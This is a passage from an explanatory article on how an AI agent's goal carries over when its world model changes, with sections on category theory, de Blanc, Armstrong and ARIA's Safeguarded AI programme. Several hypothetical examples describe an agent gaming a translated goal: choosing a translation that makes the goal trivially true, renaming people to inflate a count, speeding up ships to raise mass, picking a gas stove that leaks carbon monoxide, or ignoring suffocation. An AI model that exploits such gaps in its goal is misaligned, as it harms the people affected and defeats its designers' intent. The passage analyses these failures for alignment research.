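Another response is to make the agent keep an explicit model from the start. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that maintains a model of causes and effects and revises it after experiments. In a test of working out which genes regulate each other, the system recovered complete networks far more reliably than systems that improved individual predictions without a model of the whole network. The paper credits the explicit model, but the result supports explicit models in general rather than categorical ones in particular.

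### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort to write world models in categorical languages is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued for such languages before the programme began. davidad and Lynch (2023) argue in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* that it is hard to trust a model consisting of 100,000 lines of code with no precise mathematical meaning, especially if the model includes machine learning.

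They propose a separate definition for each class of system, with formal translations between the classes, because they don't expect one definition to suit every system. A power grid, for example, combines smoothly changing voltages, random weather and on/off switches. An engineer could translate a smooth model into a more general class to combine it with a random one. They leave the main mathematical claims as conjectures and think the research could take decades.

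ARIA's call for theory projects asked for ways to represent world models and safety requirements, and for "version control" of both. Version control is how programmers keep track of successive changes to code, including changes that several people make at once. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, lists several of the projects that ARIA funded:

- David Jaz Myers leads a team at Topos Research UK, which includes Spivak, on "double categorical systems theory". For each class of models, this theory specifies what a system is, how to compare two systems and how to combine them. The team also plans file formats for storing and changing models.
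- Matteo Capucci is developing a related theory of the languages in which people state requirements for such systems.
- Sam Staton's team at Oxford works on probability in categories and on foundations for version control that takes account of a model's meaning.
- Ohad Kammar's team at Edinburgh set out to design a language for random processes that would support versioning.

The programme changed direction as AI improved. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that could use its tools and expand the tools instead. Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to the tools.

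Ammann's plan describes a database of models that many AI agents can edit at the same time. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge their changes by comparing the structure of the models instead of their text. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the rule they broke together. It would also accept some changes only with a proof that they were correct. This resembles how CQL blocks data exports along a translation that breaks a fact, but the plan covers models of power grids or software instead of company records.

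The plan treats a neural network as a continuous function, which a larger model can include as one component. The larger model specifies the network's inputs and outputs but not the concepts the network has learned. A translation could carry the whole component into a new model, but it couldn't match those learned concepts with anything in the new model.

In May 2026, the main theoretical product, a reference definition of the modelling languages, was still an aim, as were the tools for merging models. Some smaller pieces existed. Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, the Topos Institute's online modelling program, and an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one applications team had built a software library and mathematical models of supply chains, and was working with companies to deliver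 more medicines on time.

By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active, including those led by Myers, Capucci and Staton. Kammar's was among the seven that had closed. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann says the funding for tools is fully allocated, but some money is left for applications, with cybersecurity as the first priority. The plan also calls for software that would compare a running system's observations with its world model and warn people when the two no longer agree. People and AI systems would then revise the model and its safety requirements together, but the plan doesn't specify how a requirement written for the old model would carry over to the new one.

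## Carrying a goal along a translation

An agent that replaces its world model has to work out how a goal written for the old model applies to the new one. If it has an explicit schema for each model and a translation between them, it can use Δ, Σ or Π to describe new states in old terms and then score them by the old goal. The choice of operation depends on the direction of the translation. Spivak and later researchers designed these operations for records, so using them to score an agent's options is an extrapolation. The theorems come from their work, but the scoring rules and most of the calculations do not.

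### Goals as functions on instances

The old model describes each state of the world as an instance of the old schema. A goal is then a function U that gives every instance a number, and the agent prefers states with higher numbers. U might count the rows in a table of people.

U must give the same number to two instances that differ only in their row labels. Δ, Σ and Π determine their results only up to renaming, so a goal that depended on labels would have no definite value. De Blanc similarly requires that maps between world models not depend on how anyone labels the states. For a goal about total pay, salaries must be attributes with fixed values, not row labels.

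U is an ordinary function, not a functor. In *Functorial aggregation*, Spivak (2021) explains why a total cannot behave like a query. Inserting a row gives a map from the old data to the new data, and a query turns this into a map between its two results. A total may rise after the insertion, or fall if, say, the new employee's pay is negative, and no sensible map connects the two numbers. We therefore can't use the theorems about how Δ, Σ and Π treat insertions and merges to predict whether an agent's score will rise or fall.

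### When the new model defines the old concepts

The easiest case is a translation F from the old schema to the new one, which defines each old concept in new terms. Δ then turns any new state J into an old state, and the agent can score that:

```
new state J  -- Δ_F -->  old state Δ_F(J)  -- U -->  a number
```

The agent uses its new model to make predictions and its old one to evaluate them. The composite function U ∘ Δ_F is a goal on the new schema.

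The article *ontology identification*, from Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety, has a suitable example. An agent knows about atoms but not nuclei, and its goal is to make diamond. Its programmers measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then discovers nuclear physics. Common sense suggests that it should redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, and a bond as a pair of shared electrons. As a translation, this could be:

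```
Old:  a bond  -- has as first end   -->  a carbon atom
      a bond  -- has as second end  -->  a carbon atom

New:  a link  -- has as first end   -->  a six-proton nucleus
      a link  -- has as second end  -->  a six-proton nucleus

F:    a carbon atom  goes to  a six-proton nucleus
      a bond         goes to  a link
```

In the new model, a link is a pair of electrons shared by two six-proton nuclei. The model also has types for nuclei in general, protons, neutrons and other shared electrons.

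A molecule of neopentane has five carbon atoms and twelve hydrogen atoms, with one carbon atom in the middle bonded to the other four. In the new model, the molecule has 17 nuclei and 16 pairs of shared electrons. Δ_F keeps the five six-proton nuclei and the four links between them, and drops everything to do with hydrogen. Only the middle atom has four carbon neighbours, so the score is 1, even though neopentane is not diamond. This fault is in the programmers' definition, and the translation preserves it.

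Suppose one of the outer nuclei is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Under F it still counts as carbon, and the score is still 1. Another translation could send "a carbon atom" to a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. Δ would then give four carbon atoms and three bonds, and the score would be 0. Both translations are valid functors. As *ontology identification* argues, redefining a term can settle a question of value, in this case whether carbon-14 is good enough for diamonds. It compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we describe people in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities.

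Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default inherit X's role in the goal. Someone who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should still value warmth and prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. Composition with Δ_F preserves this preference if Δ_F turns the new description of each season back into the old one, up to row labels, because each season then keeps its old score.

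De Blanc proposed the same kind of composition in 2011. The old goal is a function U on the old model's states, and composing it with a map φ from new states to old ones gives the new goal. Unlike Δ, which assigns each new state a single old state, φ assigns it a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc's method also searches for φ by comparing the two models' predictions, whereas Δ needs someone to supply F.

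According to *ontology identification*, nobody had a candidate formula for redefining a goal's terms in the way common sense suggests. Composition with Δ is one, but only for an agent that already has both schemas and F. The article also predicts that the problem will arise well before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. If the two representations are equivalent as categories, nothing in the old goal is lost. An agent that changes its model repeatedly can compose the translations, and carrying the goal in several steps gives the same scores as carrying it in one.

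A translation that merges two old concepts can produce surprising scores. In the personnel example, suppose the two-table schema is the old model and the single table T is the new one, and T contains Bob, Sue and Alice, who earn $250, $300 and $100. An old goal of maximising total pay in T2 correctly gives $650. But if the old goal counted the rows of both tables, in the belief that they listed different people, an agent following it exactly would count each of the three people twice and get a score of 6.

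### Goals stated as facts

Some goals ask for an equation to hold. Suppose the company's old schema has no rules, and the agent's goal is for all employees to work in the same department as their managers. U is 1 if Manager.isIn = isIn holds and 0 if it doesn't. The new model adds teams:

```
an employee  -- belongs to  -->  a team
a team       -- is part of  -->  a department

F:  isIn  goes to  belongs to . is part of
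```

By Spivak and Kent's invariance result, the old equation holds in Δ_F(J) exactly when its translation holds in J. The agent can therefore check the new equation directly:

```
Manager . belongs to . is part of  =  belongs to . is part of
```

| Employee | Manager | Team | Team's department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Turing | Exports | Sales |
| Turing | Turing | Home sales | Sales |
| Russell | Russell | Assembly | Production |

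The equation holds for all three employees, so the score is 1. Hilbert and Turing are in different teams, but the old goal was only about departments. If Turing moves to Assembly, the equation fails for Hilbert and the score drops to 0.

The proof of the invariance result compares the two paths row by row, so a graded goal also carries over exactly. For example, if the agent wants to minimise the number of employees who work in a different department from their manager, the old and new counts are always equal, and both are 1 after Turing's move.

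The old schema must not already declare the equation as a fact. If it did, every instance would satisfy the equation, and the agent would have nothing to do.

Someone also has to choose F for its accuracy, not for the score it produces. A functor could send Manager to the trivial path, which makes every employee their own manager. The goal would then become isIn = isIn, which is true in every state, and an agent free to pick the highest-scoring translation could pick this one. A wrong translation can also reverse a goal. Under the swap of payers and payees, an agent trying to get Ann paid would make Ann pay.

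### When the new model divides an old concept

Sometimes the translation runs from the new schema to the old one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context, such as learning that a gesture is rude in another country. A more detailed model often has several types where the old one had a single type, and the translation can send each of them to that old type. Δ then moves data from old to new, so the agent has to use Σ or Π to turn new states into old ones.

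Suppose the agent's old model had the single table T, in which every person has an SSN and a salary, and its goal was to maximise the number of people. Its new model has T1 for registered residents, with their SSNs, and T2 for paid workers, with their salaries. For the earlier data, which has three people in T1 and four in T2, Σ gives a score of 7 and Π gives a score of 2. If the agent also has the Overlap table, which records that the two Sues are the same person and so are the two Alices, Σ gives 5.

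The programmers could have meant any of these numbers. Five is right if they wanted to count everyone. Two is right if a person must have both an SSN and a salary, as everyone in the old model did. Seven would be right if nobody could be in both tables, as with the staff of two separate firms.

The structure of the schemas can't settle this, because the same structure fits different answers. Suppose the old model has one table of seats, and the new model has two tables with the same columns. If the new tables list economy and first-class seats, Σ counts each seat once. If we change only the labels, so that the tables list window seats and first-class seats, Σ counts a first-class window seat twice.

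One partial check is to describe an old state in new terms using Δ and see whether its score stays the same. As the earlier round trips showed, Σ fails on the three-person table and Π passes, while both pass if we include Overlap. But the two operations still give different results for people like Bob, who has an SSN but no salary and whom the old model could not represent. The check also works only if Δ's description is true, which it isn't for economy and first-class seats.

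The disagreement affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either give Bob a paid job or register a new resident, Emmy Noether, who has no job.

| Action | Σ | Π | Σ with Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Give Bob a job | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Register Noether | 8 | 2 | 6 |

An agent using Σ is indifferent between the two actions. An agent using Π gives Bob the job, and one using Σ and Overlap registers Noether.

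A strong optimiser might raise its score in stranger ways. Without Overlap, Π matches people by name, so an agent could raise its score from 2 to 12 by having all seven people on the two lists change their names to Alice Jones. If an agent tried to maximise the number of entries in Fong and Spivak's email summaries, with Σ it would keep people in separate groups by stopping them from writing to each other, and with Π it would encourage people to write to themselves.

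Σ works better when each new table has exactly one column for every column of the old table, which is also the condition for translating Σ into SQL. Spivak considers this special case useful because Σ then only takes unions. If the new model keeps separate tables of carbon-12 and carbon-14 atoms with the same columns, Σ combines them, so the neopentane molecule has 4 + 1 = 5 carbon atoms.

Arbital's default rule is similar to using Σ here. If someone valued "warmth", counted both chilli peppers and fireplaces as warm, and then learned that these are hot in different ways, they would by default value both kinds. But Arbital also allows that the discovery may change how they feel about one of them, which neither Σ nor Π represents. In that case, it is less obvious what should inherit the old value.

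### Totals with missing salaries

A goal of maximising total salary has a further problem, because Σ creates placeholders for salaries that the new model doesn't supply.

| Operation | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Σ | $750 plus three placeholders |
| Σ with Overlap | $750 plus Bob's placeholder |
| Π | $400 |

The first two totals are expressions, not numbers, so U is undefined for them. The agent can still make some comparisons. Raising Sam's salary by $50 adds $50 to the total, whatever Bob's placeholder stands for. But to decide whether to replace Bob with someone who earns $200, the agent would have to know whether Bob earns less than that.

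Considering every possible value of the placeholders gives a range of totals, but the right total can fall outside it. The list of salaries runs from $100 to $300, so with Overlap the total is between $850 and $1,050. If T2 omits Bob's salary of $250, the true total of $1,000 is in this range. If Bob has no job, a sensible total is $750, which is outside the range. Σ gives Bob a salary only because the old schema requires everyone to have one. Without Overlap, the range is $1,050 to $1,650, which excludes both totals because Sue and Alice are counted twice.

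Database researchers have met the same difficulty in data exchange, the study of moving data into a new schema. In 2008, Afrati and Kolaitis examined sums and similar calculations over exchanged data. Incomplete data is compatible with many possible databases, and researchers had used three different sets of these to define the answer to a query. Afrati and Kolaitis concluded that none of the three was suitable for totals. The broadest set, for example, allows databases with extra people, so a total salary would have no upper limit.

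Kolaitis and Spezzano (2013), in *The semantics of aggregate queries in data exchange revisited*, add that two logically equivalent versions of a schema mapping can give different answers to the same query. They propose keeping only the answers that hold for all equivalent versions. Σ avoids this problem because it gives the same result however the functor is written, but the salaries are still missing.

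An agent could instead assign probabilities to Bob's possible salaries and maximise the expected total, much as de Blanc's φ gives a distribution over old states. If Bob is equally likely to earn $200 or $300, the expected total with Overlap is $1,000. This makes the goal well defined, but the translation does not supply the probabilities.

### When only a common ground exists

Often neither model translates into the other, and the most the agent can find is a common ground with translations into both. It can then use Δ to reduce either model's states to their shared part:

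```
old states  -- Δ -->  shared descriptions  <-- Δ --  new states
```

The old goal carries over if it depends only on the shared part, meaning that U gives the same score to any two old states with the same shared description. We can then attach the scores to the shared descriptions and use them for new states. A new state gets no score if its shared description matches no old state's, which can happen if the old schema has a fact that the new one lacks.

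Suppose the old model is the building office's olog, with employees, managers, departments and floors. The new model has salaries but no floors, and the common ground contains employees, managers and departments. A goal of having everyone work in their manager's department carries over exactly. A goal of using as few floors as possible doesn't carry over at all, because two old states can have the same departments but different floors. If the programmers had added the two goals together, only the first part would carry over. If the common ground were empty, only a goal that gives every state the same score would carry over.

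The agent could try to recover the floors by applying Σ or Π to the shared description. If there are two departments, Sales and Production, Σ creates a separate placeholder floor for each, so the company seems to use two floors. Π puts everyone on a single floor. Neither operation uses any information about the real floors. An agent that used Σ could merge the two departments and conclude that it had saved a floor.

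### What the carried-over goal ignores

Even in the easiest case, composing U with Δ_F ignores part of the new model, because Δ_F copies only the tables and columns that F uses. If two new states differ only in other tables or columns, Δ_F maps them to the same old state, so the agent is indifferent between them.

An agent like de Blanc's might aim to keep a room at 20 degrees. Its new model might also record carbon monoxide in the air, which the old model did not represent. An electric heater and a leaky gas stove can both keep the room at 20 degrees, so if the translation sends the old temperature to the new temperature, both get the same score. If the stove holds the temperature even slightly better, the agent will choose it.

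Indifference can be harmful when resources are limited. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose goal covers only some of the things a person values. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted quantity were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

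One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the agent's goal includes only the first two. Suppose none of the four quantities can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. They start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16. The agent may at first raise the total, perhaps to 20 by reaching 5, 5, 5 and 5. But it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to about 14.1.

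Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the omitted quantities to their minimum isn't always bad for the person. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted quantities can fall far enough and if resource limits prevent the person from maintaining any given level of value while some quantity grows or shrinks without bound.

A faulty translation could also score a state wrongly without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents that score most states correctly. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so a strong enough optimiser will choose the crash. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single wrong score is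 enough to make such a disaster possible. This doesn't show that translation mistakes are likely to be of this kind. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it pick from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best.

One reply is that indifference to new features may be the correct reading of the old goal. A jeweller who wants diamonds may not care how many neutrons they contain, and learning about neutrons gives the jeweller no reason to start. U depended only on the old schema, so any preferences about new features would have to come from somewhere else. Arbital likewise holds that learning what things are made of should not, by default, affect what we value.

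This reply works if U stated everything the programmers wanted, but less well if they left something out because they hadn't heard of it. The room's owner never mentioned carbon monoxide but would object to it. Composition with Δ treats carbon monoxide the same way as neutrons, because the old schema contains neither.

The agent could ask people about each new feature before it starts to optimise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the agent's goal as the world changes can avoid the losses in their model. But an instruction to ask the programmers also needs a translation. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent which believes programmers are made of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields. If the agent does find the programmers, and they prefer the electric heater to the leaky stove, they have to add carbon monoxide to the goal themselves, because no function of the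 old description can distinguish the two rooms.

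## When the new model contradicts the old one

A translation preserves every fact in the old olog. This suits an agent whose new model only adds detail, but people usually replace a theory because part of it is wrong. An agent's old schema might include the fact that every employee works in the same department as their manager, while its new model might include an employee and manager who work in different departments. The map that sends each old concept to its obvious counterpart is then not a translation, so the agent needs either a less obvious map or a looser standard than preserving every fact.

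### Four positions or five

De Blanc tried a looser standard on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in the middle. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions.

Both corridors fit the same schema:

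```
a position  -- left        -->  a position
a position  -- right       -->  a position
a position  -- looks like  -->  a view
```

But the old corridor obeys a rule that the new one breaks:

```
right . right . right  =  right . right . right . right
```

In the old corridor, three moves right lead to the right end from any position, so a fourth changes nothing. In the new one, three moves right from the left end lead to position 4, and a fourth leads to position 5. If the old schema declares as a fact that the fourth move changes nothing, the new corridor is not an instance of that schema.

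Suppose we drop the rule and look for a natural transformation from one corridor to the other that leaves the views alone. There isn't one in either direction:

1. The left end must go to the left end, because no other position looks like it.
2. Three moves right from the left end lead to position 4 in both corridors, so position 4 must go to position 4.
3. Position 4 looks like the right end in the old corridor and like the middle in the new one, so the map would change a view.

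Ignoring the views doesn't help, because the moves near the right end still fail to match.

In the old corridor, several equivalent descriptions fit the agent's goal, position 4. It looked like the right end, moving right from it changed nothing, and it was three moves from the left end. In the new corridor, the first two descriptions fit position 5 and the last fits position 4. If the programmers had stated the goal as a view, it would carry over exactly. But de Blanc's agent has only a score for each position, and you can't tell from the scores which description the programmers had in mind. De Blanc considers position 5 the most plausible answer. He thinks position 4 could be justified at a stretch, because the corridor is longer than expected, and that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

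### De Blanc's approximate maps

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The agent's actions and observations are the same in both models. A program looks for the map φ, which sends each new state to a distribution over old ones, and for a similar map ψ in the other direction. They should come as close as possible to meeting these conditions for every action:

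```
φ, then the old action, then ψ   =  the new action
ψ, then the new action, then φ   =  the old action
φ, then the old observation      =  the new observation
ψ, then the new observation      =  the old observation
```

The first two conditions mean that either model can simulate the other. To predict a move in the new corridor, for example, the agent translates its position into the old corridor, makes the move there and translates the result back. De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The printed formula also applies a map between states to the observations, which can't be right, so the last two conditions here follow de Blanc's explanation in words.

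The program measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true result is certain, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gives it, so a perfect prediction costs nothing. The program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total, a method called hill-climbing. It can get stuck at different places, so de Blanc ran it ten times. The best run gave this φ:

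| New position | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave position 4 a score of 1 and every other position 0. Composing it with φ gives the new position 5 a score of 1 and the others 0, so the agent walks to the new right end.

The map is much less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from the new position 3 to position 4. If it used the old model and translated the prediction back, it would give position 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and position 5 about 0.50. De Blanc remarks that translating a position into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is fair for the old positions, which return to themselves with probabilities of at least 0.85, but the probability for the new position 3 is only 0.276. The agent's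 goal concerned an end of the corridor, where the map is almost exact. If the goal had been to stand at the old position 2, the new position 2 would score 1 and the new position 3 about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover an agent whose sensors or motors change. In practice, de Blanc expected programmers to write a goal for one model they understood, then have a program translate it into a family of possible models before they switched the agent on.

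### Armstrong's generalised models

Stuart Armstrong, then an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a more general account of such changes in 2020 and 2021. His 2021 slides, *"Generalised" models*, describe a model by its features, its environments and a probability distribution. A feature has a name and a set of possible values, such as "temperature" and the positive numbers. The environments are the combinations of values that the model covers. The distribution can be partial, so the model need not assign a probability to everything.

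One example is the move from the ideal gas laws to a model of bouncing atoms. The old features are pressure, volume and temperature, and the old distribution favours combinations that obey the gas laws. The new features are the positions and speeds of the atoms. A relation r connects each arrangement of atoms to the pressure, volume and temperature that it produces. Armstrong counts r as an exact map, or morphism, if probability can flow along it without any being lost or gained. For any set A of old environments and any set B of new ones, with Q0 and Q1 as the old and new distributions:

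```
Q0(A)  is at most  Q1(the new environments related to A)
Q1(B)  is at most  Q0(the old environments related to B)
```

In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) notes that the gas laws and the atoms don't meet this standard, because the gas laws are only an approximation. Suppose that, for a particular volume and temperature, the old model gives a probability of 0.9 to a pressure of 100 and 0.1 to a pressure of 97. The new model includes a second gas whose atoms attract each other, and for each of the two pressures, the arrangements that produce it have a total probability of 0.5. The first condition fails for a pressure of 100, since 0.9 is more than 0.5.

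Armstrong measures the failure by L(r), the smallest total change to the two distributions that would make r exact. Here we could change the old probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, a total change of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Armstrong also proves that, under mild conditions, one underlying model has both sets of features and accounts for both models, up to a total error of L(r). We can assign all the error to the gas laws, all to the atoms, or some to each.

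He proposes L(r) as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. It is low if the two models make similar predictions, or if they differ only in unlikely situations. If the second gas turned up only 12% of the time, L(r) would fall to 0.04. L(r) is a reasonable measure of how much the agent's predictions change, but a risky guide to how much its goal is in doubt, because an agent that likes what its old goal implies about a rare situation may be able to make that situation common.

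### Rewards that splinter

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. In one of his examples, an AI learns a reward from pictures of faces, with every smiling face captioned "happy" and every other face captioned "sad". The AI later becomes able to change the captions.

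The old model contains a fact that the new model lacks:

```
a picture  -- has a face showing  -->  a mood
a picture  -- has as caption      -->  a mood

Fact (old model only):  has a face showing  =  has as caption
```

The two moods can now differ, so sending each aspect to the one with the same name is not a translation. We can instead send both aspects to the face, or both to the caption. The old fact then holds trivially, as it did when we replaced a mobile phone's location with the region of its area code. These two translations give different rewards.

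| Picture | Reward based on the face | Reward based on the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 |
| Not smiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 1 | 0 |
| Not smiling, "happy" | 0 | 1 |

Armstrong calls both of these rewards refactorings of the old reward. A refactoring is any reward on the new features that gives each new environment the same score as its old counterpart, if it has one. Here only the first two rows have old counterparts, so any weighted average of the two rewards is also a refactoring. The old reward splinters if its natural refactorings disagree in the new model.

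The definition needs the word "natural" because without it, almost any new object would splinter a reward. If an AI's reward is the number of red objects and a new red object appears, one refactoring counts it and another counts every red object except that one. Armstrong rules out the second because it is needlessly complicated, so the definition depends on some measure of simplicity.

New data can show which distinctions matter. In another of Armstrong's examples, each training picture has one handwritten digit above another, and the two always match. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but a program could just as well use the left half of either digit. If it later sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ. It then has two candidate rewards to consider instead of hundreds. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published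 a test in which a program has to produce such candidates, and he says ordinary training methods can do this.

### Doubts about the category

Armstrong presented generalised models at Finding the Right Abstractions, an online summit in May 2021. Spivak, Baez, Patterson and Wentworth also spoke. Hirsh reports in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the summit grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on AI safety.

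David Jaz Myers gave the talk closest to the problem of contradictory models. If all our models are equivalent, we can treat as real whatever stays the same when we move between them. If they aren't, Myers suggested, what is real depends on how we handle disagreement, and we have to build that into the mathematics. Hirsh also noticed a pattern in the conversations. A safety researcher would ask how to build an AI with some property, such as truthfulness, and someone else, often a category theorist, would start analyzing the concept itself.

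Armstrong's slides list the formalism's weaknesses. He describes most changes of model as a refinement, which adds detail, followed by an improvement, which corrects the probabilities. The category handled changes of environment well but didn't properly include features or improvements, so it left out the step in which a new model contradicts an old one. The measure L(r), published two months later, was partly a response to this omission. In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong wrote that he was "not fully sold on category theory as a mathematical tool", though he found that it forced him to think carefully.

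A category theorist who examined the formalism in May 2022 found a more basic problem. A relation records only whether an old and a new environment are compatible, so the same relation is consistent with many ways of distributing the models' probabilities. The looser maps that Armstrong introduced for contradictory models also lack a clear interpretation, and even an ordinary update on evidence doesn't meet his conditions for them. When an agent learns that a room is warm, for example, every environment with a cold room is left without a counterpart in the new model. The critic concluded that nobody had yet found the right class of maps, and that category theory would be of little use until someone did.

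As a repair, the critic suggested replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over pairs of old and new environments. We can use such a distribution to calculate how likely each old environment is given a new one, which is the kind of map de Blanc used. But a joint distribution exists for any two models, since we can always pair their environments at random. We would still need a criterion, like de Blanc's, for choosing a good distribution.

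Armstrong told AXRP in 2022 that he didn't know whether the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. He expected to learn more from experiments. Pärnpuu argued in 2016 that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems of different difficulty. The ways a concept can fail do seem to need separate treatment.

### Phlogiston

Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. In their view, a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could absorb no more of it. Antoine Lavoisier instead explained burning in terms of oxygen, and modern chemistry has no phlogiston. Suppose an agent with the old theory had the goal of keeping a room's air as free of phlogiston as possible.

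An exact translation could send "a portion of phlogiston" to an empty type in the new model. Δ then gives an empty phlogiston table for every new state. If the old schema has only aspects that start from phlogiston, such as "is in a room", every old fact about phlogiston holds, because the table has no rows that could violate it. The agent therefore gets a perfect score whatever it does, even if the people in the room suffocate. If the old schema also has an aspect that ends at phlogiston, such as "a piece of charcoal contains a portion of phlogiston", this translation fails, because every piece of charcoal would need an entry from an empty table.

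A common ground works better if the old theory tied phlogiston to something in both models, such as candles, jars or rooms. If a fact in the old model determined the amount of phlogiston in a room's air from how long a candle would burn there, any two old states with the same burning time had the same score. The goal then carries over as a preference for air in which candles burn for a long time.

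De Blanc's method should give a similar result. It would match new states with little oxygen to old states with a lot of phlogiston, because both predict that a candle will go out. The match would be worse for metals, which gain weight when they burn. In the old model, a burning metal releases phlogiston and so should get lighter.

Armstrong told AXRP that air and fire, as the ancient Greeks understood them, have no real successors in modern physics. Some predictions people made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will fall. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that people still largely agree about which things around them are air. Armstrong asked whether the atmosphere of another planet would count. A concept from a failed theory may therefore still be usable in familiar conditions, which is enough for a goal that applies only in those conditions.

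The AI Alignment Forum's example of a believer who loses faith in God is harder. Suppose the believer thought that God was pleased exactly when people gave to the poor. By the same reasoning as for phlogiston, the goal of pleasing God carries over as a preference for giving to the poor. Some people do keep that preference after losing their faith, but under the old goal, giving mattered only because it pleased God.

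### Honour and mass

Other concepts split. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. The word now covers reputation, personal integrity, chastity and a readiness to take revenge, which people in an honour culture may have seen as a single thing. His slides also mention a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These commitments were compatible at the time, but within a few years Yugoslavia had broken up and Croatia was fighting for independence, and the person's strong preferences didn't determine which side to take.

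Newtonian mass is a more precise example. In Newton's physics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and all observers agree on its mass. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. If an object with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 60% of the speed of light, its momentum is 1.25 kg times its velocity. Its "relativistic mass" of 1.25 kg therefore gives the correct momentum when multiplied by velocity, but this mass depends on the observer. All observers agree on the rest mass, but multiplying it by velocity gives too small a momentum.

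If momentum and velocity keep their meanings, an exact translation cannot map Newtonian mass to any quantity in relativity. In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that nothing determines whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. He said that it "partially denoted" both, so a Newtonian statement is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

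In an AXRP interview, Armstrong gave a different view. Asked whether there had been many ways to carry energy and inertial mass over into relativity, he said not really, but added that physics may look this way only because people have forgotten the alternatives they discarded. His example of a concept that split is temperature, which now has one successor in physics and another in the study of how hot things feel.

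The choice between rest mass and relativistic mass matters if the goal is to maximise the total mass of a fleet of spacecraft. An agent that uses rest mass would load more cargo, while one that uses relativistic mass could raise its score by making the ships go faster. The common ground determines this choice because it has to leave out one of Newton's two rules. If it keeps the rule for momentum, mass must map to relativistic mass, and if it keeps the rule that all observers agree on mass, mass must map to rest mass.

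De Blanc's method would probably divide a fast-moving object between two old descriptions, one with a mass of 1 kg and one with a mass of 1.25 kg, much as it divided position 3 between two old positions. With equal weights, the object would count as 1.125 kg, and the agent would still gain something by speeding up the ships. The weights would depend on how well each description predicted the agent's observations, not on which kind of mass the programmers wanted.

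### Temperature

Many concepts survive a change of theory but hold only approximately in the new one. An exact translation cannot keep a law that is off by one part in a million, any more than one that is completely wrong. A common ground can leave out the law and keep the quantities, so a goal of keeping a gas at a certain pressure and temperature can survive the failure of the ideal gas laws. Probabilistic maps suit approximate concepts best. Almost all the arrangements of atoms that matter in practice correspond to a narrow range of temperatures, so the score a state in the new model gets under the old one is nearly certain.

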